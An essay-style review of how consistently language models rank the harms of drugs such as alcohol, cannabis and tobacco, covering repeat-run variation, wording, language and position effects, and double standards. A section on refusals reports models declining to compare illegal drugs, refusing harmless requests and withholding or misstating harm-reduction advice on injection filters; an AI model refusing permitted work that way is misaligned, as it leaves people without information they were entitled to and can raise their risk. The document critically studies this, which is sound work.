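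On the first reading, the figure doesn't measure whether the drugs stay in the same order. Suppose a model scores alcohol, cocaine and ketamine 8, 7 and 6 in one run and 6, 7 and 8 in the next. The average is 7 both times, but the order has reversed. Exam totals can also stay stable while individual answers change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice*, GPT-3.5, an even older model, took the same 335-question exam five times. It got between 201 and 208 answers right each time, but only 67% to 79% of its answers stayed the same from one attempt to the next.

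The second reading allows a rough estimate of how often drugs would change places. If each drug's score follows a bell curve from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.8 and independently of the other drugs, the difference between two drugs' scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13. The table shows how often the drug with the lower long-run average would score higher in a given run.

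| Gap between the two drugs' long-run averages | In a single run | In the average of 40 independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 46% | 29% |
| 0.33 points | 38% | 3% |
| 1 point | 19% | Almost never |
| 3 points | 0.4% | Almost never |

With 28 drugs on a scale from 1 to 10, neighbouring drugs can be at most 0.33 points apart on average, which is nine points divided by 27 gaps. So even if ChatGPT had used the whole scale, a single run would put neighbours in the wrong order at least 38% of the time on average. The published order comes from averages, so it would look much more stable than the list any one user receives. If the drugs were spread evenly over the whole scale, Kendall's tau between two single runs would still average about 0.78.

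These figures may understate how stable the ranking is, because if a run is harsher on every drug, the scores rise together and the order changes less. They may also overstate it, because ChatGPT copying its earlier answers within a conversation would have lowered the 0.8. There is some support for this second possibility in the only question whose spread has a clear meaning, which asked ChatGPT to rate its own knowledge of drug harm. Its ratings averaged 8.3 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.2 over the 40 response sets. That question is vaguer than one about heroin, though, so the drug scores may well have varied less.

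Alcohol and the amphetamine item had the same average, so they are the most likely to switch places when the model is asked again. One user might read that alcohol is the fifth most harmful drug, and another that it is sixth or seventh. The order of alcohol and cannabis is probably much less likely to change, because many drugs separate them on ChatGPT's list. If their averages were three points apart, cannabis would be ranked as more harmful than alcohol in about one run in 250.

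### Repetition in related tasks

Apparently, no published study has asked a model from 2025 or 2026 to rank drugs repeatedly in independent conversations. Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* had six 2026 models vote on which drug does the most long-term harm, but the models read each other's arguments and could reconsider, so it did not test whether a model gives the same answer when asked again. The only evidence for newer models is indirect and comes from other health questions.

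The closest match to ranking drug harms is probably rating something on a graded scale. For *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, researchers had GPT-5-mini judge, in five independent runs, how likely various flaws were to have distorted the results of published studies. The model gave the same rating all five times in 62% of 1,019 assessments, and its ratings leaned the same way in 90%. Gemini-3 was about as consistent. The 62% is a strict measure, because a single different rating means the five don't match. The published breakdown implies that any two runs agreed roughly 76% to 84% of the time. Consistency also varied widely by type of flaw, with all five ratings matching in 90% of cases for one type and only 32% for another.

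Larger models may be more consistent, but their variation also seems to be concentrated in a few items. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, researchers asked GPT-5 the same eight questions about a cancer research paper thirty times, and 92.5% of the 240 answers were stable. Six of the questions got the same answer every time, so the 18 unstable answers were all to the other two questions, where they made up 30% of the answers. For a second paper, the answers to five of the eight questions never changed. A drug ranking would probably vary in the same way, with heroin always above magic mushrooms and most of the changes among drugs that the model scores almost equally.

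Written advice looks steadier, partly because reviewers can overlook differences in phrasing. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots by asking them the same questions about breathing problems twice. Reviewers judged the two answers clinically consistent in 94.0% of 150 pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1. The answers contradicted each other outright in only one, three and five pairs respectively. A ranking is a stricter test of consistency, because two replies can describe the dangers of alcohol in much the same way and still rank it differently.

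### What a sound test would need

A better test would start every run in a new conversation, with memory and web search switched off. It would use one dated version of the model and record the temperature. The main test should use the ordinary temperature setting, because setting it to zero would make the answers look more stable than the ones people get. The prompt should specify either per-user harm or population harm, and it should stay identical in every run, including the order of the drugs. Otherwise the test would also measure how much the ranking depends on the wording.

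The number of runs needed depends on how rare a reversal the researchers want to detect. If alcohol ranks above cannabis in all of *n* independent runs, the true rate of reversals could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That is 3% for 100 runs and 1% for 300. This approximation is too high for small numbers of runs, but even the exact calculation for five runs without a reversal allows a rate of up to 45%. Recovery Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in a neighbouring field that used more runs. It asked ChatGPT-4 whether lorazepam or clonazepam was better for withdrawal, 50 times with each drug named first.

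Researchers should then report, for every pair of drugs, the share of runs *p* in which the first ranks above the second. Two independent runs disagree about that pair with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the expected value of Kendall's tau between two runs is

1 − 4 × the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all pairs.

Tau alone would not show which pairs cause the trouble. It would also help to report how often the first place changes hands.

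Other summary statistics can also mislead. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, several models scored the same short clinical summaries five times. Every model looked very reliable by the intraclass correlation (0.88 or more), which is high when scores vary more between summaries than between runs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures exact agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. Easy contrasts between drugs could inflate the intraclass correlation for drug scores just as they inflate tau.

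The test should also ask for answers in more than one form, to check whether they agree. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) asked 29 models to recommend mental health interventions for described cases and, separately, to rate the options. Depending on the model, between 3% and 14% of recommendations were options that the model had rated below zero for the same case. A model might likewise score cannabis as less harmful than tobacco on a ten-point scale, then name cannabis when asked which of the two is more harmful. The test should count refusals and unfinished lists separately, because dropping them could make a model look more consistent than it is.

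These tests take few conversations if the list is short. The 28 Swedish substances make 378 pairs, so asking about each pair 100 times would take 37,800 conversations. Six drugs make 15 pairs and would take 1,500 conversations, few enough to repeat the test on several models.

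## Does the ranking change with the wording or with the model?

Different models can also disagree about which drug does the most harm. In Opper's *Which is most harmful long term?*, a 2026 debate, six models had to choose among seven drugs or "other". Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast chose alcohol, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 chose tobacco, and Sonar Pro chose methamphetamine. Only four of the 15 possible pairs of models agreed.

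### Six models and three readings of harm

The models disagreed mainly about what to count.

| Model (developer) | Choice | Harm it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Alcohol | Total harm, including harm to others |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Alcohol | Total harm, including harm to others |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | Alcohol | Total harm, including harm to others |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Tobacco | Total death and chronic disease |
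| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Tobacco | Total deaths, and how long the damage builds up |
| Sonar Pro (Perplexity) | Methamphetamine | Lasting damage to each user, especially to the brain |

Kimi and Gemini cited almost the same death tolls, about 8 million a year from tobacco and 3 million from alcohol. Kimi chose tobacco based on these figures, but Gemini chose alcohol because smoking mostly harms the smoker, while drinking also leads to violence and fatal crashes. GPT-5.4 called alcohol a "very defensible" choice if the question covered harm to others. Claude noted that the question did not say "per user", but Sonar Pro disregarded the death tolls because they depend on how many people use a drug.

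The words "long term" also affected the answers. Grok, Kimi and Sonar Pro all discounted fentanyl because it tends to kill quickly. Without those two words, some models might well have chosen an opioid.

These explanations may not be the real reasons for the votes. Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable* describes a fixed reply format with a vote and the reasoning for it. If the vote came first, each model was justifying a choice it had already made. A better test would specify one kind of harm and check whether the six models then agreed.

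The session has other limits. Opper sells access to AI models, and the roundtable is a public app rather than a study. The published replies come from the second round, after the models had voted independently and then read each other's arguments. No model changed its vote in these replies, but the other models' arguments clearly influenced what each one wrote. The session also asked only one question and ran each model once, so differences between models can't be separated from ordinary variation between runs, and GPT-5.4 might have chosen alcohol on another run.

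We also can't infer much about how a model ranks the other drugs from the one it puts first. Two models could differ on whether alcohol or tobacco comes first and still put the other five drugs in the same order.

### The same order with a different impression

Models can also agree on an order and still describe it misleadingly. In an informal audit in 2026, one person asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok ten questions about nicotine products, once each, in new anonymous chats. One question asked whether vaping was safer than smoking, and another suggested that it was worse. All four assistants ranked vaping as safer both times, so the leading question did not change the order.

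The auditor nevertheless judged the framing of 35 of the 40 answers to be at least slightly misleading, and found a factual inaccuracy in 28. All eight answers that compared vaping with smoking had a framing problem. The most common was comparing vaping with using no nicotine, which makes the benefit of switching from cigarettes look smaller. Every answer about nicotine pouches included a warning that safer does not mean safe. That is true, but a smoker might remember only the warning and keep smoking.

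A ranking does not show how much more harmful one drug is than another, and "safer" can mean slightly less risky or much less risky. A chatbot could rank alcohol as more harmful than cannabis every time but describe the difference as trivial in one answer and enormous in the next. Kendall's tau between the two rankings would still be 1.

The audit is weak evidence about how often this happens. The auditor was neither a clinician nor a tobacco researcher, scored all the answers alone, and did not test what readers took from them. Two of the assistants also changed versions during the audit. The agreement on vaping and smoking is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the scoring, but those two are easier to compare than alcohol and tobacco.

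### Option order, labels and answer format

In the sedative study mentioned earlier, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT-4 the same question with the two drugs in both orders. According to the Recovery Research Institute, the model chose lorazepam in 32% of the 100 replies and clonazepam in 17%, and refused to choose in 51%. The answers varied, but these figures combine the two orders, so they don't show whether the order had any effect.

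The same researchers had ChatGPT-4 produce 100 rewrites of the background to a question about quitting heroin. The question itself, whether it was safe to detox at home, stayed the same. The model answered no to 77 versions and yes to 23. Without a matching test that repeats one version 100 times, we can't tell how much of this split came from the rewording.

The researchers also set the temperature to 1.5 instead of the default 1.0. If random sampling alone produced the 77–23 split, the temperature formula implies a split of about 86–14 at the default setting.

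Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, ran a much larger test of how a question's format affects the answer. They gave several models 50,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes had to kill one group of people or animals and spare another. Renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed 20% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four models in this test, and 53% of those from the smaller Llama 2 7B. Swapping the two cases changed 19% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers and 78% of Mistral 7B's. Across 16 formats, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer every time in only 12.6% of the dilemmas, and the other three models did so in less than 2%.

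These figures somewhat overstate the effect of wording. Some of the prompts asked which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving, which arguably changes the question. The researchers also left random sampling on, so some answers would have changed without any rewording. The models did much better when one option killed people and the other killed nobody, so they could evidently follow the instructions but struggled with the harder choices.

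Oh and Demberg also showed that a model's tendency to choose one option can look like a moral value. In the dilemmas from an earlier study, Case 1 spared the old about three times as often as it spared the young. Llama 2 tended to answer "Case 1", so its answers appeared to favour the old. A drug survey that always listed alcohol before cannabis would have the same flaw, because a model that tended to choose the first option would appear to rank alcohol as more harmful.

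Newer models are much less sensitive to the order of the answer options when a question has a correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on thousands of exam questions, placing the correct answer in each position from A to D. The gap between the best and worst positions was 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 15.3 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Telling models to think step by step reduced the gap for most of them, from 8.1 points to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. The answer's position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

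The order of the options can matter more when there is no correct answer. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas about competing values, 40 times each, and swapped the options in half of the runs. In 61% of the dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8, used through a subscription command-line tool, usually gave the same letter in both orders. In one dilemma it answered B all 40 times, although swapping the options reversed what B meant.

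Opus favoured the same letter in both orders of the options in 61% of the dilemmas. This share fell to 39% when the researchers connected to the model directly, and to 22% when they also switched on reasoning. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it fell from 100% to 22% with reasoning on. A model with no preference would do this in about 34% of the dilemmas by chance, so only the 61% and 100% figures clearly indicate a problem. People who use the same model through different software may therefore get answers of quite different quality.

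The usual remedy for position effects is to ask in both orders and average the results. But a model that always answers B will choose alcohol half the time and tobacco half the time, and the average will make it look as if the model considers them equally harmful. Won and colleagues recommend also reporting how often a model gives the same letter when the options are swapped.

The answer format can matter more than small changes of wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. The edits had hardly any effect, since verdicts also changed in 4% to 13% of cases when the text stayed the same. Retelling the story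 from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts.

Two structured prompts that differed only in how they laid out the task led to the same verdict 67.6% of the time. With free-form advice as a third format, all three agreed in only 35.7% of cases. Part of that drop probably comes from the scoring, because another model had to convert the free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who did the same for a sample agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

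A chatbot might therefore rank drugs one way in a numbered list and imply a different ranking in a few paragraphs of advice. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, the verdicts that varied most when the question was repeated were also the most likely to change with the wording. If drug rankings follow the same pattern, the pairs of drugs most likely to change places when the question is reworded are those that already do so when it is repeated.

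### How pairwise answers can form a cycle

When a model compares drugs two at a time, a cycle can arise even if every answer is sensible. Suppose it compares alcohol, tobacco and heroin in pairs, and each pair brings a different harm to the fore:

- Alcohol or tobacco? Alcohol, because of violence and drink-driving.
- Tobacco or heroin? Tobacco, because it kills far more people.
- Heroin or alcohol? Heroin, because an overdose can easily kill the user.

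Each answer is defensible, but together they fit no ranking.

The combined results can also contain a cycle even when every run is coherent. Suppose the model applies one of three standards in each run, using each standard equally often.

| Standard | Most harmful | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm to society | Alcohol | Tobacco | Heroin |
| Difficulty of giving up | Tobacco | Heroin | Alcohol |
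| Danger of a single dose | Heroin | Alcohol | Tobacco |

Alcohol ranks above tobacco on the first and third standards, tobacco above heroin on the first and second, and heroin above alcohol on the second and third. Researchers who added up the runs would find a two-thirds majority for each of these judgements. Together the majorities form a cycle, though no single run contained one. The same thing can happen in elections when voters with sensible preferences vote on three candidates two at a time.

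Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such patterns in seven models that anyone can download. The models compared pairs of items from sets of 50, for example choosing the funnier of two jokes or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The researchers used several wordings, presented pairs in both orders and used random labels.

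They then checked whether random variation around a single ranking could explain the results. If so, a model that picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule by more than chance would allow, even when the wording and order were held fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

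A mixture of several coherent rankings often predicted the models' choices on new pairs better than a single ranking did. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and for the half-lives of radioactive isotopes. Half-lives are a matter of fact, so a mixture does not have to reflect competing values. City populations are also a matter of fact, and DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 US cities by population in some of its apparent rankings and 41st in the most common one.

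A cycle among drugs could therefore come from confused information about one drug or from the use of several standards of harm. Not all models show the pattern on every task. A single ranking could describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on three of the four tasks, but not on jokes. All seven models are fairly small, so the leading commercial models may well behave differently.

Asking about the same kind of harm in every question should remove cycles caused by changing standards. Any remaining cycles would probably reflect confusion about the facts or an effect of how the questions are worded or arranged.

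### The language of the question

Some models change their answers a lot from one language to another, and others hardly at all. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had models vote on 48 Swiss referendum proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh, using the government's texts. GPT-5.4 was consistent across the four languages on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral Large on only 50%. Barmettler set the temperature to zero, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the difference. Limited training in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers, may explain some of it.

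The effects of form can also be larger in some languages than in others. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2's scores varied with the position of the right answer by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 points in Chinese, even when the model was told to think step by step. DeepSeek-V4's scores varied by less than 4 points in all five languages.

Evidence is mixed on how much the language of a question changes the values models express. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found systematic differences between languages in models' moral judgements, which translation alone could not explain. In *GYROval* (2026), translating the questions shifted eleven models' value scores more than repeating them did, but left the models' overall profiles largely intact. Translation could similarly raise or lower every drug's score a little while few drugs change places in the ranking.

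Clear criteria may make models' judgements more consistent across languages. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) measured how accurately models judged values in different languages. When the prompt gave only definitions, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst languages. A detailed scoring guide tended to narrow such gaps, reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 points to 11.

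None of these tests covered drug harms, and translating questions about drugs raises additional problems. The usual word for "drug" in another language may cover only illegal substances, which would leave out alcohol and tobacco. A model may also answer a question in Japanese as if the user lived in Japan.

### When a different answer is reasonable

If the model does assume this, a different ranking of population harm would not necessarily be a mistake, because countries differ in which drugs people use and how often. Researchers sometimes ask for such differences deliberately, as when Näslund and colleagues requested separate rankings for Sweden and the world. But the harm that a given dose does to one person's liver should not depend on the language of the question.

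A model's answers to two different questions can easily look inconsistent. This explains much of the mismatch in *Curbside Chatbots*, the November 2026 audit in which 3% to 14% of each model's recommendations were treatments it had rated below zero. The ratings, from −3 to +3, were specifically for first choices, but the free-form questions asked, for example, whether the model would recommend any medications, so a model could recommend a treatment it had rated poorly as a first choice without contradicting itself.

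A treatment can be a bad first choice but still worth trying if others fail. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, models recommended deep brain stimulation, which involves surgically implanting electrodes, in 95% of their answers about procedures, yet they rated it −1.8 on average. Of the 408 answers that mentioned it, 382 reserved it for patients whom other treatments had not helped. When the question didn't specify a type of treatment, the share of recommendations that contradicted a model's own ratings fell to between 0% and 7%.

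The models also gave different advice to different people. They suggested lisdexamfetamine in 92% of answers to clinicians' open-ended questions about treating binge-eating disorder, but in only 18% of answers to patients' questions. This difference may be justified, since patients cannot prescribe the drug for themselves. It would be harder to justify telling a doctor that alcohol is more harmful than cannabis and telling a patient the reverse, if both had asked about the same kind of harm.

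A model can also reach different conclusions about policy without changing its view of the drugs. In Opper's *What do you think of the argument made by cannabis advocates*, all four models agreed that cannabis should be legal because it is less addictive than alcohol or tobacco. When Opper applied the same argument to Japan, four of six models disagreed, though none of the six disputed that cannabis is less addictive. One of the four was GPT-5.4, which had accepted the general version.

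The mention of Japan could justify a different verdict, because drug use there is low and several models gave this as a reason for caution. But GPT-5.4's main objection, that being less addictive than a legal drug is not enough to justify legalisation, applies to any country. Its change of position may have been a response to Japan or random variation, and one run of each version is not enough to tell which. Gemini 3.1 Pro also came to disagree, but only after reading the other models' arguments.

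Researchers could separate the effects of form and meaning by asking about per-user harm and population harm separately, with each question in several orders, formats and languages. The two rankings could legitimately differ from each other. But if the per-user ranking changed between versions of the question by more than it usually varies between repeats of the same version, that would be an effect of form.

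For a vague question such as Opper's, researchers could prompt the model to specify which type of harm it is judging before it names a drug, then compare only answers about the same type of harm.

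## Do models judge alcohol and cannabis by the same standard?

A model that always ranks alcohol as more harmful than cannabis may be responding to real differences between the drugs, or it may be judging alcohol more strictly. In *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, ChatGPT-4 rated alcohol as much more harmful than cannabis, as the expert panels had, which fits either explanation. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change the drug's name and keep everything else the same. Martin Lopez, Joyer and Thompson (2025) came close to this in *What is addiction?* with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

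### One explanation, two contexts

The participants were Americans aged 21 to 30 who drank alcohol every week, and most had also tried cannabis. The researchers asked them, "Explain to me like I'm five, what is addiction?" without naming a drug. GPT-4o then rated, from 0 to 10, how far each answer showed each of the 11 symptoms of addiction in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. GPT-4o rated each symptom in a separate request, so one rating could not influence the next. The researchers ran this procedure ten times with the manual's section on alcohol in the prompt and ten times with its section on cannabis, and averaged the results.

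Both contexts used the same answers, so nothing the participants wrote can explain a difference in the ratings. If the researchers had compared answers about alcohol with answers about cannabis, a gap in the ratings might only have shown that people describe the two drugs differently.

One participant wrote that addiction is when "your body really needs something or else you feel sick", even though the thing is bad for you. In a single run, GPT-4o rated this answer 2 out of 10 in the alcohol context for each of three symptoms: neglected duties, abandoned activities and continued use despite health problems. In the cannabis context it gave 0 for all three, although the participant had described wanting something harmful. Some of that gap could be random, but when averaged over ten runs and 149 answers, the ratings differed significantly between the two contexts for seven of the 11 symptoms.

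| Symptom | Context with the higher ratings | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending a great deal of time on the drug | Alcohol | 0.88 |
| Failing to cut down | Alcohol | 0.53 |
| Neglecting duties at work, school or home | Alcohol | 0.53 |
| Giving up other activities | Alcohol | 0.31 (recalculated) |
| Continuing despite health problems | Alcohol | 0.30 |
| Craving | Alcohol | 0.17 |
| Using the drug in dangerous situations | Cannabis | 0.75 |

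The effect size here is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.88 means that about four answers in five got a higher rating in the alcohol context. It does not measure how many points higher they were, because a small difference can produce a large *d* if it appears in nearly every answer. Averaging ten runs also makes *d* larger because it reduces random noise.

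The result for craving is weak. With 11 tests, there is a fair chance of at least one "significant" difference by luck, and the simplest correction requires a p-value below 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. Craving fails with a p-value of 0.04, while the other six differences pass. The article also gives an effect size of −0.08 for giving up activities, which must be a mistake. Dividing the test statistic by the square root of the number of answers gives 3.81/√149, or 0.31, and the same formula reproduces the other six effect sizes.

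### Why high reliability did not prevent the bias

GPT-4o was quite consistent from run to run. Its average reliability, again measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.86 in both contexts.

That figure cannot reveal a bias between the contexts. If the alcohol context had added exactly one point to every rating in all ten runs, the correlation within that context would not have changed, because the runs would still have agreed with each other. A model can therefore be consistent across repeated runs while treating two drugs differently every time, and more repetitions would only measure that difference more precisely.

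The bias toward seeing more addiction in alcohol also varied by symptom. GPT-4o found more dangerous use in the cannabis context, and across answers, the gaps on different symptoms were only weakly correlated (0.16 on average).

### What the participants believed

Before explaining addiction, the participants had separately described the benefits and harms of alcohol and of cannabis. GPT-4o rated these descriptions for the same 11 symptoms. Alcohol scored higher on using more than intended, trouble with other people, dangerous use and continuing despite health problems. Cannabis scored higher only on withdrawal. The result for dangerous use differs from the test with identical text, where GPT-4o had tended to rate cannabis higher.

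Martin Lopez and colleagues compared the two sets of gaps and concluded that the participants were more biased towards alcohol than the model was. The participants' gap was larger on five symptoms, and the model's was larger only on time spent on the drug. The result for withdrawal, one of the five, may be a copying error. Its printed statistics are identical to those for continuing despite health problems, and the participants' descriptions had leaned towards cannabis on withdrawal.

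A bigger problem is that GPT-4o rated the participants' beliefs as well, again with a different section of the manual for each drug. The gap in those ratings therefore combines what people wrote with whatever the context added:

gap in rated beliefs = difference in what people wrote + effect of the context.

The explanations of addiction measure the effect of the context alone. If that effect is the same for both kinds of text, subtracting it leaves the difference in what people wrote. Participants would then have linked dangerous use to alcohol even more strongly than the raw ratings suggest, because the context shifted those ratings away from alcohol. The slight lean towards alcohol on time spent would come from the model, not the participants. Human raters who did not know which drug each text was about could check this.

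It also seems wrong to call the gap between participants' descriptions of the two drugs a bias without further evidence, because alcohol may well cause more trouble with other people than cannabis does.

### When a difference is a double standard

Alcohol can kill through overdose or withdrawal, and cannabis rarely, if ever, kills in either way. A model that rates alcohol as more dangerous for these reasons is applying the same standard to both drugs. It applies a double standard if it judges the two drugs differently when everything relevant to the question is the same.

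By that test, the GPT-4o result looks like a double standard in how the model reads text. Its task was to detect symptoms in a passage, and real differences between the drugs don't affect whether a passage mentions neglected duties. GPT-4o may have interpreted the vague word "something" using what it had learned about drinkers or cannabis users, which would be reasonable in conversation but is an error in this task. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o would also exaggerate alcohol's harm in a ranking.

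The text of DSM-5 might explain some of the gap. It words the 11 symptoms in effectively the same way for both drugs, but it also describes how each disorder usually develops and affects people's lives. If the prompts included those descriptions, GPT-4o received different background information in each context. That could explain the gap but wouldn't justify it, because the passage was the same. One way to check would be to use the alcohol section in both contexts, replacing "alcohol" with "cannabis" in one. If the gap disappeared, the manual's other text would be the likely cause.

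### Same harm, different substance

A newer experiment came closer to holding the drugs' effects fixed. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a story about two patients who needed the same kidney. The patients were identical except that one drank heavily, abused drugs, smoked or ate badly, depending on the version. Every version stated in the same words that the habit could harm kidney function and sometimes lead to kidney failure.

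The type of habit made almost no difference. It had no significant effect on how responsible the models held the patient for the kidney failure (p = 0.65) or for missing out on the transplant (p = 0.84). In a second version of the story, without the bad diet, it did not significantly affect the models' judgments of who should get the kidney (p = 0.98). Ratings of responsibility for the habit itself did differ (p = 0.023), but the averages were within 0.12 points on a five-point scale.

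This is the best evidence that current models can treat alcohol and other drugs alike when the prompt states the harm, but it has weaknesses. The stories used the word "drugs" without naming one, so they did not test cannabis. "Abuses drugs" also sounds harsher than "heavy alcohol consumption". The results combine all the models, so a model stricter about alcohol could have cancelled out one stricter about drugs. The kidney question could have shown only a small difference, because the models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of cases.

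Hosseini and colleagues also asked about all the habits in one conversation, which could have led the models to repeat earlier answers. When they reran the experiment with each question in a separate conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Their main conclusions held, but the comparison of the four habits appears to come from the original run.

The two experiments are compatible. GPT-4o received vague text and could fill in missing details, while the kidney stories spelled out the harm. A model might well treat drugs equally when the text states their effects and unequally when it has to infer them.

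There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that changes only whether a drug is legal, or that swaps alcohol and cannabis while fixing their effects, and then asks a model to rate harm. It would not be hard to run. Researchers could write one description of typical effects for each drug and put each name on both descriptions. The results might look like these invented ratings:

| Effects described | Labelled "alcohol" | Labelled "cannabis" |
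|---|---|---|
| Alcohol's | 8 | 7 |
| Cannabis's | 5 | 4 |

With the correct labels, alcohol scores 8 and cannabis 4. Three points of that four-point difference come from the effects and one from the name, and only the one from the name suggests a double standard. The descriptions would have to be nearly complete, because otherwise the model could reasonably use the name to infer what they left out. They would also have to be believable, because a model told that cannabis causes fatal overdoses may reject the premise.

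Testing the effect of legal status takes more care because the law causes some of a drug's harm, for instance when buyers cannot know its strength. If a prompt fixed the dose and purity and asked only about damage to the body, the law would be irrelevant, so a model that still rated the drug differently when it was called illegal would be applying a double standard.

### Unequal refusals

Models can also treat drugs unequally by declining to discuss some of them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) prints a reply in which a model refuses to compare cocaine with methamphetamine on the grounds that comparing illegal drugs might encourage someone to use them. The prompt had invited the model to decline unsafe requests, apparently on behalf of a user with a drug addiction, so this one reply is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. But a concern about encouraging use would also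 apply to comparing beer with spirits.

Some safety rules treat legal and illegal drugs mostly alike. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a set of categories and examples for training safety filters, puts illegal drugs, tobacco, alcohol and cannabis under the same rule. A model should not encourage anyone to use them, but it can explain their effects. The law matters only for production, which a model should not help with where it is illegal. A model that followed this rule would compare alcohol with cannabis, or cocaine with methamphetamine, but it might help with home brewing and refuse to help grow cannabis.

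Models differ in whether their refusals of such requests follow a drug's legal schedule. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked models how to make various chemicals, including 50 controlled drugs. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 87% of requests for drugs in Schedule I, the strictest category in US law, but only 21% for those in Schedule IV. Claude Opus 5 refused about 38% for Schedule I and none for Schedule IV. GPT-5.5 refused more than 90% in every schedule, and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none.

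The decline for Gemini and Opus could reflect the drugs' legal status, but also their danger, since Schedule IV consists largely of medicines classed by law as less open to abuse. None of these requests involved alcohol, and asking for a recipe is very different from asking about harm.

Comparing two drugs from the same schedule removes the difference in federal law. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) found that models refused 33% of requests about growing psilocybin mushrooms and none about growing cannabis, although both drugs were in Schedule I. DeLeeuw suggests that state laws, the commercial cannabis market and the drugs' cultural reputations may all contribute. Each category had only three or four prompts, so 33% could be a single refusal. A follow-up with 27 prompts found a difference in the same direction, but the models were small and few people use them as chatbots.

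Indirect evidence suggests that a rule can lead models to refuse a request even when little harm is at stake. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or unfairly applied. Models gave usable advice in 24.6% of 19,430 responses. When the request posed no separate danger, they still refused 59.6% of the time. If models respond to drug laws in the same way, they may be more reluctant to discuss an illegal drug than an equally harmful legal one.

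Refusals can also leave people at greater risk. Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, asked four chatbots about filters that make injecting crushed tablets safer. In July 2025, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 12 questions, while Llama 4 and a version of DeepSeek R1 refused to explain how to use a filter. DeepSeek also wrongly advised against filters, calling them a health risk. For alcohol, Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support*, gave seven chatbots 25 prompts about a fictional drinker over seven days. Comparing the two studies can't show whether chatbots apply a double standard, because injecting tablets and drinking too much raise different questions and carry different risks.

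A fair comparison would use matched questions, such as how to lower the risks of drinking at a party and how to lower the risks of using cannabis at one. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) notes that AI guidance that is lawful in one US state may be unlawful in another. Researchers could also test the effect of the law by asking the same question about cannabis as a user in Colorado, where it is legal, and as a user in Idaho, where it isn't. The answers should differ on the risk of arrest, but not on what smoking does to the lungs or whether alcohol is worse than cannabis for the liver.

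## Where do a model's harm rankings come from?

When a model treats alcohol and cannabis differently, the difference has four likely sources. The model's training text contains rankings published by expert panels. It also contains a lot of ordinary writing about drugs, from news reports to forum posts, which carries popular attitudes. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves towards users, can favour some answers over others. Finally, a chatbot with web search reads new pages while preparing an answer.

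These sources overlap, since a forum post may quote an expert panel and a search may return an article from the training text. Each source still leads to different predictions about the rankings.

| Source | Where alcohol would tend to rank | What should change the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Published expert rankings | First overall, about fourth for harm to users | Asking about drugs that no panel has ranked |
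| Popular attitudes | Lower than the experts put it, with some illegal drugs higher | Replacing a drug's name with a description of its effects |
| Post-training | Wherever the developer's training examples push it | Testing the model before and after post-training |
| Web search | Wherever the retrieved pages put it | Switching search off |

### Recall of published rankings

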